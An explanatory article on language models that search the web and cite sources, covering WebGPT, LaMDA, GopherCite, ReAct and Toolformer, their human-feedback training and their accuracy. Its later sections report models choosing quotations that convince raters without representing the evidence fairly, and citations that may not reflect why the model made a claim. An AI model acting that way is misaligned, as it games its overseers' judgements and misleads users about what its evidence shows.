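# Language models that search the web and cite sources: training with human feedback, accuracy, and risks from retrieved pages

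## Why language models were given a browser

Some language models answer questions by sending a query to a search engine, reading pages from the results, copying passages from them and writing an answer that cites those passages. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described an early system of this kind, which they built at the AI company OpenAI by training its GPT-3 model to use a text-only web browser. Google now places similar answers above its ordinary search results, where more than two billion people a month see them. The reasons for giving language models a browser lie in how the models acquire knowledge.

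### What a language model knows, and where it goes wrong

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called parameters. In pre-training, developers run huge quantities of text through the network, have it predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one), and adjust the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. To write, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a Google dialogue model of up to 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text.

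A language model needs some knowledge of the world to predict words well. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALM* that BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in missing words, correctly supplies "pound" as the currency of the United Kingdom. But the network stores such facts only implicitly in its parameters, so it is hard to tell which facts it holds or where, and storing more of them requires a bigger network.

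Language models are trained to produce likely continuations, which may not be true. Thoppilan and colleagues observe that a large model, given the opening sentences of a news article, will continue in brisk, confident journalistic prose because news articles read that way, but with no link to any trustworthy reference. When one of them asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model's first draft praised her later work and described her as one of the artists who inspired Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

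Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such errors statistically, as ordinary classification errors. A network that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some of the false ones. They argue that the errors survive later training because most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and zero by declining to answer, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess.

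Language models also go out of date. Developers collect the pre-training text up to some date, so the parameters contain nothing later. A larger network does not help with questions whose answers change over time, such as Thoppilan and colleagues' examples, "How old is Rafael Nadal?" and "What time is it in California?" More training on newer text does help, but *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) identifies the expense of updates, along with the difficulty of tracing where a fact came from, as the key limitation of keeping knowledge in parameters.

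Nakano and colleagues sort a model's false statements into two groups. Imitative falsehoods are those that the training objective rewards, such as common misconceptions. Unlimited data and computing power would not remove them, because people do write these things. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, its answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Non-imitative falsehoods occur when the model fails to meet the training objective. They include most hallucinations, which the researchers define as false statements that look plausible at a glance. The Miró claim is a fair example, since presumably no book on either artist contains it and a better predictor of text would not have produced it.

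A browser helps more with missing facts than with popular misconceptions. A page about Gascoigne supplies a fact that the model's parameters lack. For the broken mirror, the answer may depend on which page the model opens, because many pages repeat the superstition. The two problems are also harder to separate if Kalai and colleagues are right that scoring rewards guesses, because training then encourages some hallucinations too.

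### Fine-tuning and human preferences

A pre-trained model cannot operate a browser because the text it was trained on did not include the browser's command format. Developers add such skills by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. WebGPT's examples were demonstrations, recorded as people answered questions with the same browser. Researchers call training on such recordings behaviour cloning. A narrow skill can require very little fine-tuning. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, for just 60 steps of 128 examples each. It then quoted its sources word for word about 75 per cent of the time on examples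 outside its training set.

A model that copies its demonstrators is unlikely to become much better than them. Learning from human preferences can help it improve further, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would write. In each comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of comparisons until its score for an answer predicts which answer people would choose. The score can replace a rater's judgement when there are too many answers for people to read. Developers can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), or use reinforcement learning to change the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods are limited by how well the raters can tell a sound answer from a merely persuasive one.

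### Retrieval by similarity, and search as an action

Before WebGPT, researchers who wanted to give a language model outside text mostly used a retriever. This is a component that cuts a body of text such as Wikipedia into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that related texts get similar vectors. It converts the incoming question into a vector as well. The relevance of a passage is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them number by number and add up the results), and the highest-scoring passages go to the language model together with the question. In REALM, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a sum over passages *z*:

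p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

The system computes the probability of an answer by summing over passages. Each term multiplies the language model's probability for the answer, given the passage, by the retriever's probability for that passage, which grows with its relevance score. In practice the sum covers only the few highest-scoring passages. Since both factors are smooth functions of the parameters, a single training signal improves the retriever and the language model together. Guu and colleagues show that training raises a passage's score exactly when the correct answer is more probable with that passage than it is on average, so nobody needs to label which passages are relevant.

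In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) attached a retriever of this type to a network that writes free text, and searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia. The method is still called retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to RAG. Raters compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues and found the RAG clue more factual in 42.7 per cent of pairs, and the clue from a similar network without retrieval more factual in 7.1 per cent.

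Lewis and colleagues also tested whether they could update the system without retraining it. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked who held each office. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia, 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. When the archive and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was only 12 and 4 per cent. Swapping the archive therefore updated the answers, but the system was still only as current as its archive. A Wikipedia snapshot cannot answer "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", a question in one of their test sets.

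The other weakness of a fixed retriever is that it runs the same way every time. It searches with the question as the user phrased it and returns a handful of passages. The model cannot try other search terms or open the full article.

Nakano and colleagues had the model do the searching but left the ranking of documents to an existing search engine, Microsoft's Bing. The model searches by making tool calls, in which it writes a short command, for instance to run a search or follow a link, and a program carries it out and returns the result as text. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, calls a model passive if it only takes in a query, and more active if it generates queries of its own.

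On its second pass over the Gascoigne draft, LaMDA sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and received a snippet from an Australian gallery's website. It sent the same query again and got the next result, a snippet saying that Gascoigne had practised avant-garde Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The reply to the user included the flower arrangement, with a link, but did not mention Miró.

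When search is an action the model takes, it can use a large, current index and make several attempts at a question. It also leaves a log of queries and pages that a person can read afterwards. However, each query can introduce an error, and a single smooth training signal cannot pass through a commercial search engine, so developers have to teach the model to search through demonstrations and rewards.

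In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted PaLM, a large Google model, to alternate written reasoning with Wikipedia searches on questions that need two or more articles. They then examined 50 failed runs, along with 50 failures of the same model reasoning from memory alone. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the from-memory failures and none of the failures with search. Of the failures with search, 23 per cent came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47 per cent from faulty reasoning, which sometimes meant the model repeated the same thought and search in a loop.

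Overall, search slightly lowered accuracy on the multi-article questions, from 29.4 per cent exactly right when the model answered from memory to 27.4 per cent. On a fact-checking test, it raised accuracy from 56.3 to 60.9 per cent. The search tool was deliberately crude and returned the first five sentences of a named article, so the 23 per cent probably overstates the trouble a model would have with a real search engine. Yao and colleagues got their best score on the multi-article questions, 35.1 per cent, when the model used a majority vote among its from-memory answers whenever the search run failed to finish.

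### From WebGPT to everyday search

WebGPT appeared in December 2021, LaMDA in January 2022 and GopherCite in March 2022. Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA's search step on dialogues in which crowdworkers looked up the model's claims and rewrote its replies. GopherCite, by Menick and colleagues, has a design somewhere between the other two. It sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, and its training concentrates on reading the results and quoting them exactly. All three systems relied on large amounts of human judgement.

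ReAct, in October 2022, needed only a handful of worked examples in the prompt to get PaLM to search. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) then had a model produce most of its own training data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. After fine-tuning on the resulting text, the model could use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search, and it completed factual statements better than GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. Schick and colleagues note that what helps a model predict text may differ from what people find useful. Their tests also allowed only one call per input, which ruled out anything like browsing.

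Search engines are now the most visible source of cited answers. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Its conversational AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users by May, and searches there were on average three times as long as traditional ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares First AI Mode Usage Data After One Year*. These are Google's own figures, and the count for Overviews includes people who came across a summary without asking for one. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. They received an Overview for 13.7 per cent of all queries and for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions.

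Xu and colleagues report that a model from Google's Gemini family generates Overviews, running alongside the company's ordinary ranking system. Overviews are therefore closer to retrieval-augmented generation than to a model that operates its own browser. Research agents, which make many searches on one question and write a report with citations, are more direct successors to WebGPT.

### Why the first designers wanted citations

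Nakano and colleagues required references mainly to help their raters. Without references, a rater judging an answer on an unfamiliar subject must research it independently, and often lacks the expertise to do so even with a search engine. With a quotation attached, the rater only has to compare a sentence with a passage. The researchers expected this to make judgements more accurate. They also expected raters to agree more often, because it is much easier to write clear instructions for checking a claim against a source than for checking whether it is true. When raters agree more often, each comparison is more useful for training the reward model. Raters had so much trouble spotting subtle hallucinations in long answers that the researchers never directly tested whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 on them.

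LaMDA gave a web address, so readers had to find the relevant lines on the page themselves. Menick and colleagues required GopherCite to show those lines, and restricted its output so that anything it presented as a quotation matched the source exactly.

Checking a claim against a quotation is convenient, but both teams acknowledged that the rater then relies on evidence the model selected. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards references that raters will find convincing, whether or not these represent the evidence fairly. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could pick misleading passages even from authoritative sources.

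## Building the browser and the quoting format

GPT-3 takes in text and produces text, so Nakano and colleagues built it a browser that works entirely in text. At each step, a program gives the model a written description of what the browser currently shows, the model replies with one command, and the program carries it out.

### WebGPT's browser

| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Search *query* | Sends the query to Bing and shows a page of results |
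| Clicked on link *number* | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page: *text* | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote: *text* | Saves the passage as a reference, if it occurs on the current page |
| Scrolled down or up *1, 2 or 3* | Scrolls that many times |
| Top | Goes to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
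| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops browsing and skips the answer |

If the model writes anything other than a valid command, the program ignores it but still counts it toward the model's action limit. The commands cannot fill in forms or edit pages, and the researchers relied on this restriction to keep the risk of live web access low.

Before saving a quotation, the program searches the current page for the passage, ignoring capitalization, spacing and links. For a long passage, the model can write just the beginning and the end. The program stores the passage, with the page's title and domain name, only if it finds a match, so the model cannot save a quotation it made up.

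To make a web page readable for a language model, a script downloads it, simplifies it with Mozilla's Readability software and converts the result to plain text. The script also extracts the text of PDFs, and shows an error message for formats it cannot read. It replaces each image with its alternative text, the short description that some web authors supply, or with the word "Image" if there is none. The model therefore cannot see the data in a chart that has no description. The script replaces each link with a number, the link's text and, if it leads to another site, the domain, all inside unusual brackets. It replaces any such brackets in the page's own text so that ordinary text doesn't look like a link.

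The model's only memory of earlier steps is the description, which contains the question, the quotations saved so far, a list of past actions, the title of the current page, the scroll position and the text at that position. If the model reads a useful paragraph and leaves the page without quoting it, it loses that text. Quoting is therefore a way to take notes as well as collect citations. The people who recorded demonstrations did not see the list of past actions, because they could remember what they had done.

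One sample description comes from a session on the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The model had taken four actions:

1. It searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts".
2. It opened a page called "Gifts From Crows" on a birdwatching site.
3. It quoted a passage that identifies crows and their relatives as the only animals known to give gifts to humans.
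4. It went back to the search results, where the first link was a guide to making friends with crows.

If the model stopped browsing at this point, the program would give it a new prompt containing the question and the saved passage, numbered 1, with its title and domain. The model could then write that crows are unusual in giving presents to people, and put "[1]" after the sentence. But it would have nothing to cite on how to encourage them, which is what the user asked, so it would do better to open the guide and quote some advice first.

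Browsing ends when the model issues an end command, reaches the maximum number of actions (100 in the main evaluations), or has saved quotations up to a maximum total length. The answering phase follows if the model has saved at least one quotation and has not marked the question as nonsense or controversial. In this phase the model sees only the question and the quotations, so it cannot return to a page to check a detail or read the text around a quotation.

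Nakano and colleagues printed a complete answer to a randomly chosen question about why society treats some words as bad. The model had saved five passages: three from one Vermont Public Radio page, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the language-learning company Babbel. Its answer cited only two of them, both from the radio page, and followed their wording closely. The references under a WebGPT answer thus include passages the model collected but didn't cite, which can make the answer look more widely sourced than it is.

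### Keeping the answers out of reach

Most of WebGPT's questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A search for one of these questions could easily lead to the original thread, where users had already voted on the answers. The model could then score well by copying the top answer, which would show little about its ability to research a question. So the researchers removed all links to Reddit and Quora, a question-and-answer site, from search results and web pages.

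Copies of a thread can also appear on other sites, so the program blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question, or with the reference answer if there was one. The model saw an error message instead. This would block a page that repeated the whole 13-word crow question, but not one titled "How to train crows to bring you gifts". A question of fewer than ten words can never trigger the rule, and a page that paraphrases the thread gets through. The rule can also block a legitimate page that happens to contain the question in the same words.

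### How much of the searching to leave to the model

In GopherCite, by Menick and colleagues, the model writes many answers to the user's question. It works through Google's top results in turn, using one result for each answer. The program then shows the user the answer that the reward model scores highest. The system can therefore try several sources even though the model doesn't search or learn to search.

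The benefit of choosing among many answers depends on where the documents come from. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether answers to 115 factual questions were reasonable replies and were sufficiently supported by their quotations. Before reinforcement learning, the model's first answer passed 50 per cent of the time with documents from Google and 58 per cent with documents from Wikipedia only. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the pass rates were 80 per cent with Google and 75 per cent with Wikipedia. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so chance could explain the reversal. It is still plausible, because the open web has both more useful pages and more useless ones than Wikipedia, and selection helps most when quality varies.

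GopherCite reads much more of each document than competing systems. Its prompt can hold about 4,000 tokens, and it cuts long pages down to a region around the snippet that Google returned. However, it supports each answer with one quotation, so it does poorly on questions that require evidence from two places.

LaMDA reads very little and searches only after drafting a reply. Thoppilan and colleagues gave it a toolset of a calculator, a translator and a search system. The program passes each request to all three and joins their outputs, so the model does not choose among them. If the model's output begins with "TS", for toolset, the program runs the rest as a request. If it begins with "User", the program sends the rest to the person. In one example, the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The model sends "Rafael Nadal's age" to the toolset, receives the figure 35 and corrects the reply.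 It can also make further requests before replying.

Drafting first lets the model search for the claims it is about to make. But the queries then depend on what the model wrote without searching, and a wrong draft can lead it to search for the wrong thing, as with the query about Miró and Gascoigne. The search system returns single facts or snippets of one or two sentences. These are quick to read, but the model cannot open the page to look for a qualification further down.

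WebGPT can rephrase a query, compare the results and keep reading. This flexibility may require up to a hundred steps per question, and the model has to learn every step from people.

### Interleaving searches with written reasoning

WebGPT issues its commands without explaining them. In ReAct, the method that Yao and colleagues tried on PaLM, the model writes a short "thought" before each action. A thought might split the question into parts, note a date from the last result or suggest another search term. It has no effect on the outside world and produces no result. Its only effect is on the model's context, the text that the model has in front of it when it writes the next token. If c is the context at step t and â is a thought, then

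c(t+1) = (c(t), â(t))

The program adds the thought to the end of the transcript. The model then writes an action, which can search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. The program also adds the action and its result to the transcript.

ReAct keeps the full transcript, while WebGPT keeps only a summary. Keeping everything means the model does not have to select in advance what it will need later. The transcript grows with every step, but it stayed manageable in Yao and colleagues' experiments. They stopped each run after seven steps on the multi-article questions and five on the fact-checking test, and each search returned little text. A session of a hundred actions on full web pages would fill the context much faster.

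The thoughts made only a small difference. When Yao and colleagues removed them from the examples in the prompt and left only the actions, a setup they describe as loosely resembling WebGPT, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on the multi-article questions and 2 points on fact-checking. Choosing when to search mattered more. In one variant, the model first answered a fact-checking question several times from memory and searched only if no answer won a majority. This raised accuracy to 64.6 per cent, nearly four points above ReAct alone.

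*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the interleaved reasoning helps. In its experiments on AlfWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household tasks, success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explained it. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected performance. A household game differs greatly from web search, so these results do not show that thoughts are useless for research questions, but they do suggest caution about attributing gains as small as two points to the thoughts.

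Prompting also needs a very large model. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. These models had trouble learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of them.

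Developers still use the pattern. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, describes the same cycle of thought, tool call and observation, adding each result to the context for the next decision. *The Art of Prompt Design*, a tutorial for Guidance, a library for controlling language model output, combines the pattern with ideas found in LaMDA and WebGPT. Its prompt contains worked ReAct examples in which the model searches the web, reads numbered snippets, extracts relevant quotations and searches again if necessary. The tutorial explains that the quotations are meant to reduce hallucinations.

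### Learning when a call helps

A person must still write the examples for ReAct, and those examples determine when the model searches. Schick and colleagues wanted Toolformer to learn when to search from calls it had inserted into ordinary text. A prompt for each tool contained a few examples of its use, and the model inserted a call wherever it assigned a high enough probability to starting one.

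Most of these calls were useless. To filter them, the researchers used the model's prediction loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at position i, with some added text z placed in front of the passage, the loss is

L(z) = −Σ w(j−i) · log p(x(j) | z, x(1), …, x(j−1))

where x(j) is the token at position j, the sum runs from j = i to the end of the text, and the weights w add up to one. The first token after the call has a weight of one third. The weights then decline steadily to one fifteenth for the fifth token and zero after that, so a call counts as useful only if it helps almost immediately.

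The program computes this loss three times: with the call and its result, with the call but no result, and with no call. It keeps the call only if the first loss is lower than both others by at least a set threshold. The second loss is needed because the wording of a question can reveal what comes next, which might improve the prediction without the tool's result.

One passage in the training text gives the length of the Nile. The model inserted a question about the length just before the figure, and the tool returned 6,853 km, matching the text. This lowered the loss by 2.08. Because the loss uses natural logarithms, the next few tokens became about eight times as probable, on a weighted geometric average. In a sentence about hospital patients, the model unnecessarily divided 85 by 23. The result raised the loss slightly, so the filter rejected the call.

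The filter makes mistakes. For a web page with the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!", the model searched Wikipedia and found a passage about a pop song called "Fast Train". The passage is irrelevant to the page, but it lowered the loss by 0.92, enough to pass the loosest threshold for which Schick and colleagues report results. They suggest that a little of this noise may be useful because it teaches the model not to follow every result blindly.

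After fine-tuning on the filtered text, the model writes a call in the middle of a sentence, and the program pauses it, inserts the result and lets it continue. The model had learned to some extent when to call. On one set of factual statements it used a tool for 40 per cent, mostly those it would have got wrong alone. But on a set of web questions it searched too rarely, for only 8.5 per cent, and answered 19.3 per cent correctly. The researchers then had the program start a call whenever the opening symbol was among the ten most likely next tokens. This made the model search for every question and raised its accuracy to 26.3 per cent, but it no longer chose when to search.

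GPT-3 still did better than Toolformer on that set and on two other sets of questions. Schick and colleagues attribute this partly to their simple search engine and partly to the model's inability to rephrase a failed query or look through several results. Their method could not have taught it either skill, because the model generated each call in the training text independently and no call built on another. Search-R1, a later system, avoids this limit by rewarding whole sequences of searches that end in a correct answer.

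### From a web address to an exact quotation

The simplest citation is a web address. LaMDA learned from replies in which crowdworkers had put the address at the end or attached it to particular words. Facts that come directly from LaMDA's search system or calculator, such as the current time, have no address.

Each citation number in a WebGPT answer refers to a saved passage, stored with its page's title and domain. A paragraph can draw on several passages from different sources. The program guarantees that each passage comes from the cited page, but it does not check where the model puts the numbers, so a "[3]" can follow a sentence that passage 3 does not support.

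GopherCite writes the claim, the title and the quotation as a single piece of text:

`%<Claim>%(Document title)%[Quote from document]%`

Menick and colleagues showed their raters a nearly perfect answer to a question about the tilt of the Earth's axis. In this syntax it would read:

`%<23.4°.>%(Axial tilt)%[Earth currently has an axial tilt of about 23.4°.]%`

Because the parts have fixed markers, a program can separate them and display the claim and the evidence in different boxes. It can also use the markers to track which part the model is writing and restrict which tokens can come next, a technique called constrained sampling. Inside the claim, the program allows every token. After the claim, the model must give the title of a document in its prompt. Inside the quotation, the program allows only tokens that match a continuous passage in the documents, so the model can choose where to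 start and stop quoting but cannot change the wording.

WebGPT's program gets a similar result by checking a quotation after the model has written it. A failed check uses up one of WebGPT's actions. In principle, GopherCite's model cannot misquote at all, but its software was a prototype with missing features, and the researchers still had to penalize malformed or inexact quotations, wrong titles and empty claims during reinforcement learning.

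An exact quotation does not help if the passage is irrelevant. Menick and colleagues tested this on ELI5 questions with Gopher, the model underlying GopherCite, before any fine-tuning. When they used a prompt and constrained sampling to get quotations, raters judged only 21 per cent of the answers both reasonable and supported. The figure was 42 per cent when a simple program instead picked the sentences that overlapped most with the model's answer, though the comparison is not quite fair because this method also chose among eight attempts. Still, constrained sampling was not enough to make the model pick good passages, and it needed further training to do so.

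Some true claims have no suitable quotation to support them. One example from Menick and colleagues is that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Unless somebody has written this down, the only support would be a list of every president's occupations. A system that must quote will tend to avoid such claims or attach a passage that only seems to support them.

### Whether the quotation is the reason for the answer

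A reader who sees a claim with a quotation beneath it will naturally assume that the model drew the claim from the quotation. GopherCite writes them in the opposite order. Its probability for the whole output is

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) · P(evidence | answer, question, c)

where c stands for the retrieved documents. The model first writes an answer with the documents in view, and then looks for a passage to fit the answer it has written. It may have taken the answer from that passage, from another part of the document or from its own parameters. Menick and colleagues say plainly that they make no attempt to ensure that the evidence reflects the model's reason for the claim. They even list as an advantage that one can give the model a finished claim and have it supply the quotation, in which case the quotation cannot be where the claim came from.

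WebGPT collects quotations before it writes, then answers using only the question and those quotations as input. This makes it more likely that the quotations shaped the answer. But the model can still add things it learned in pre-training, and it may have chosen search terms and passages to fit an answer it was already likely to give. The log records which pages it opened and which passages it saved, but not why it chose them.

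A model's written thoughts may not show how it reached its answer either. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* says ReAct's visible reasoning makes it clear how the model constructs its answer. That is hard to reconcile with the AlfWorld experiments, in which the content of the thoughts did not account for the model's success. A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. In WebGPT, a researcher could alter a saved quotation before the answering phase. GopherCite writes its answer before the quotation, so the researcher would have to alter the document instead.

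## Collecting human demonstrations and judgements

To train WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues paid contractors to record 6,209 demonstrations and make 21,548 comparisons. More than 90% of the questions came from ELI5. The rest included trivia, school science and requests to fact-check every claim in another model's answer.

### The people and the hours

The researchers first hired 10 freelancers through Upwork, then 46 people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. They received a video and detailed written instructions, and worked a paid trial of a few hours while the researchers checked their output by hand. They were paid hourly, so they did not earn more by rushing.

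A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for totals of roughly 1,550 and 3,600 hours. Together, that is nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Labelling tasks are usually quick and repetitive, but Nakano and colleagues saw no straightforward way to split theirs into much simpler ones.

Five contractors supplied about half of the data, so a few people's habits could strongly influence the model. The researchers sampled 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" from a model trained only on the demonstrations. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The researchers list the contractors' viewpoints as one possible cause, along with the pre-training text, the search results and their own team.

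### Comparing two answers

For each comparison, the rater worked through these steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relied on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim was, and how relevant it was to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
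6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, useful information and coherence.
7. Decide which answer was more useful overall.

The ratings in the last two steps used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For the overall rating, the instructions asked raters to use their judgement but to consider unsupported information first, then whether the answer addressed the core question, then any extra helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and usually irrelevant material last. A short answer with a source for every claim would therefore tend to beat a fuller one with an unsupported claim.

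A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to research anything themselves. When the researchers later compared WebGPT with Reddit answers, they removed the citations, hired new contractors and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. The researchers used those judgements only to evaluate the finished model.

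Under the training instructions, a false claim could count as supported if it appeared on a page the rater trusted. The allowance for common knowledge has a similar weakness, since a rater who believes a popular misconception may accept it without a reference.

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the overall rating, and they merged "much better" with "better". Training it to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, they required the full procedure for only one comparison in ten. For the rest, raters had to give only the overall rating. The earlier steps may still have made raters more careful, but if a rater chose an answer because one claim in the other had no source, the training data recorded only the preference. The 19,578 comparisons they released include the questions, quotations, answers and strength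 of preference, but not the marks on individual claims.

Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed 73 per cent of the time, and a contractor and a researcher agreed 74 per cent of the time. A tie set against a definite preference counted as half an agreement. Pure guessing would give about 50 per cent. As a rough guide to what 73 per cent means, ignore ties and suppose that each rater independently picks the better answer with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

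p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p of about 0.84, so each rater would be wrong about one time in six. Real raters do not make independent mistakes, though. If a plausible quotation misleads both raters, they agree, which raises the agreement rate. The rate measures how consistently people apply the instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether they notice a misleading answer.

### Starting from the model's own answers

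Menick and colleagues used model-written answers in place of human demonstrations. They prompted Gopher with a few worked examples to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, then asked contractors which ones were good. About 5,000 of the good answers became GopherCite's first training set. The fine-tuned model then wrote new answers for people to rate, and the researchers repeated the cycle four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5. This produced 33,242 rated pairs for training the reward model.

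GopherCite's raters saw two answers to a question, each with a quotation and the title of the page it came from. They marked each answer on two criteria:

- **Plausible:** the answer would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- **Supported:** the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true, without further information.

An answer can meet one criterion and fail the other. When asked for a town on the River Aire in West Yorkshire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered Castleford and quoted a sentence about the Castleford Tigers. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, presumably because the quotation mentions neither the river nor the county. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and included a quotation that supported this claim. The answer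 doesn't explain why, and raters marked it supported but implausible.

If only one answer met both criteria, raters were instructed to prefer it. Otherwise they could favour the answer that was more helpful, more fluent or quicker to read, for example because its evidence was shorter. Favouring shorter evidence saves readers time, but it can also reward the model for leaving out context.

The instructions warned raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might be lies. They also told raters to use only the information on the screen, and the software hid each page's web address to discourage outside research.

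To find reliable raters, the GopherCite researchers had 100 people judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. They kept the 24 people who agreed with them at least 85 per cent of the time, both on the two criteria and on the preferred answer. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who produced all the training data. The 85 per cent figure is an admission threshold and leaves out ties, so it does not show that GopherCite's data were more consistent than WebGPT's. Selecting people who agree with the researchers also does not correct errors that the researchers would make themselves.

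### What each method costs and teaches

Menick and colleagues describe human demonstrations as the standard method, but an expensive one. Judging answers can also be slow. Comparing two WebGPT answers took two-thirds as long as writing a demonstration. GopherCite's raters had an easier task because each answer was a short claim with a single quotation.

Filtering a model's own answers can only make it more reliable at things it already does some of the time. Gopher could already read a document and copy a passage from it. WebGPT's human demonstrators could teach skills that GopherCite did not need, such as choosing search terms and deciding when to leave a page. ReAct later got PaLM to search with a handful of examples, which suggests that a sufficiently capable model could generate its own browsing sessions for people to filter.

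Human demonstrations can also show a model when to avoid a direct answer. Menick and colleagues point out that some of WebGPT's demonstrations dodged the question, so the model could learn to do the same. They trained their own model, GopherCite, to always answer.

GopherCite's training made more use of its raters' judgements. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on answers rated both plausible and supported, and trained the reward model to predict that combined judgement as well as the preference. This taught the reward model something about why an answer was good, which it couldn't learn from the preference alone.

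### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, even if the quotation supported it. The researchers also told raters to assume that Wikipedia was always correct.

The researchers tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3 per cent of its answers both plausible and supported. The researchers then had the same answers judged without their quotations but with TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and only 22.2 per cent were rated both truthful and informative.

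When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers plausible and supported, although their comments suggest they could see the claims weren't true.

Some of this gap arises because TruthfulQA scores answers on literal truth, while a person who asks what Red Bull gives you may well want the slogan. Requiring a quotation from a source also contributes, since there may be no page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. GopherCite did better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because articles exist that debunk the ten per cent myth.

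### Evidence chosen to convince the rater

A genuine, accurate quotation can also mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer citing one study when several others failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only that study has no reason to object. GopherCite's reward model also has no basis for scoring the answer lower, because it receives the quotation without the rest of the document.

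Nakano and colleagues thought they saw early signs of such cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They chose 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. The affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than the others, but the researchers considered 60 questions too few for a firm conclusion. The cause is also unclear, because a loaded question can lead to a loaded search query, which brings up pages that share the assumption. The model may therefore find one-sided evidence without having learned to please raters.

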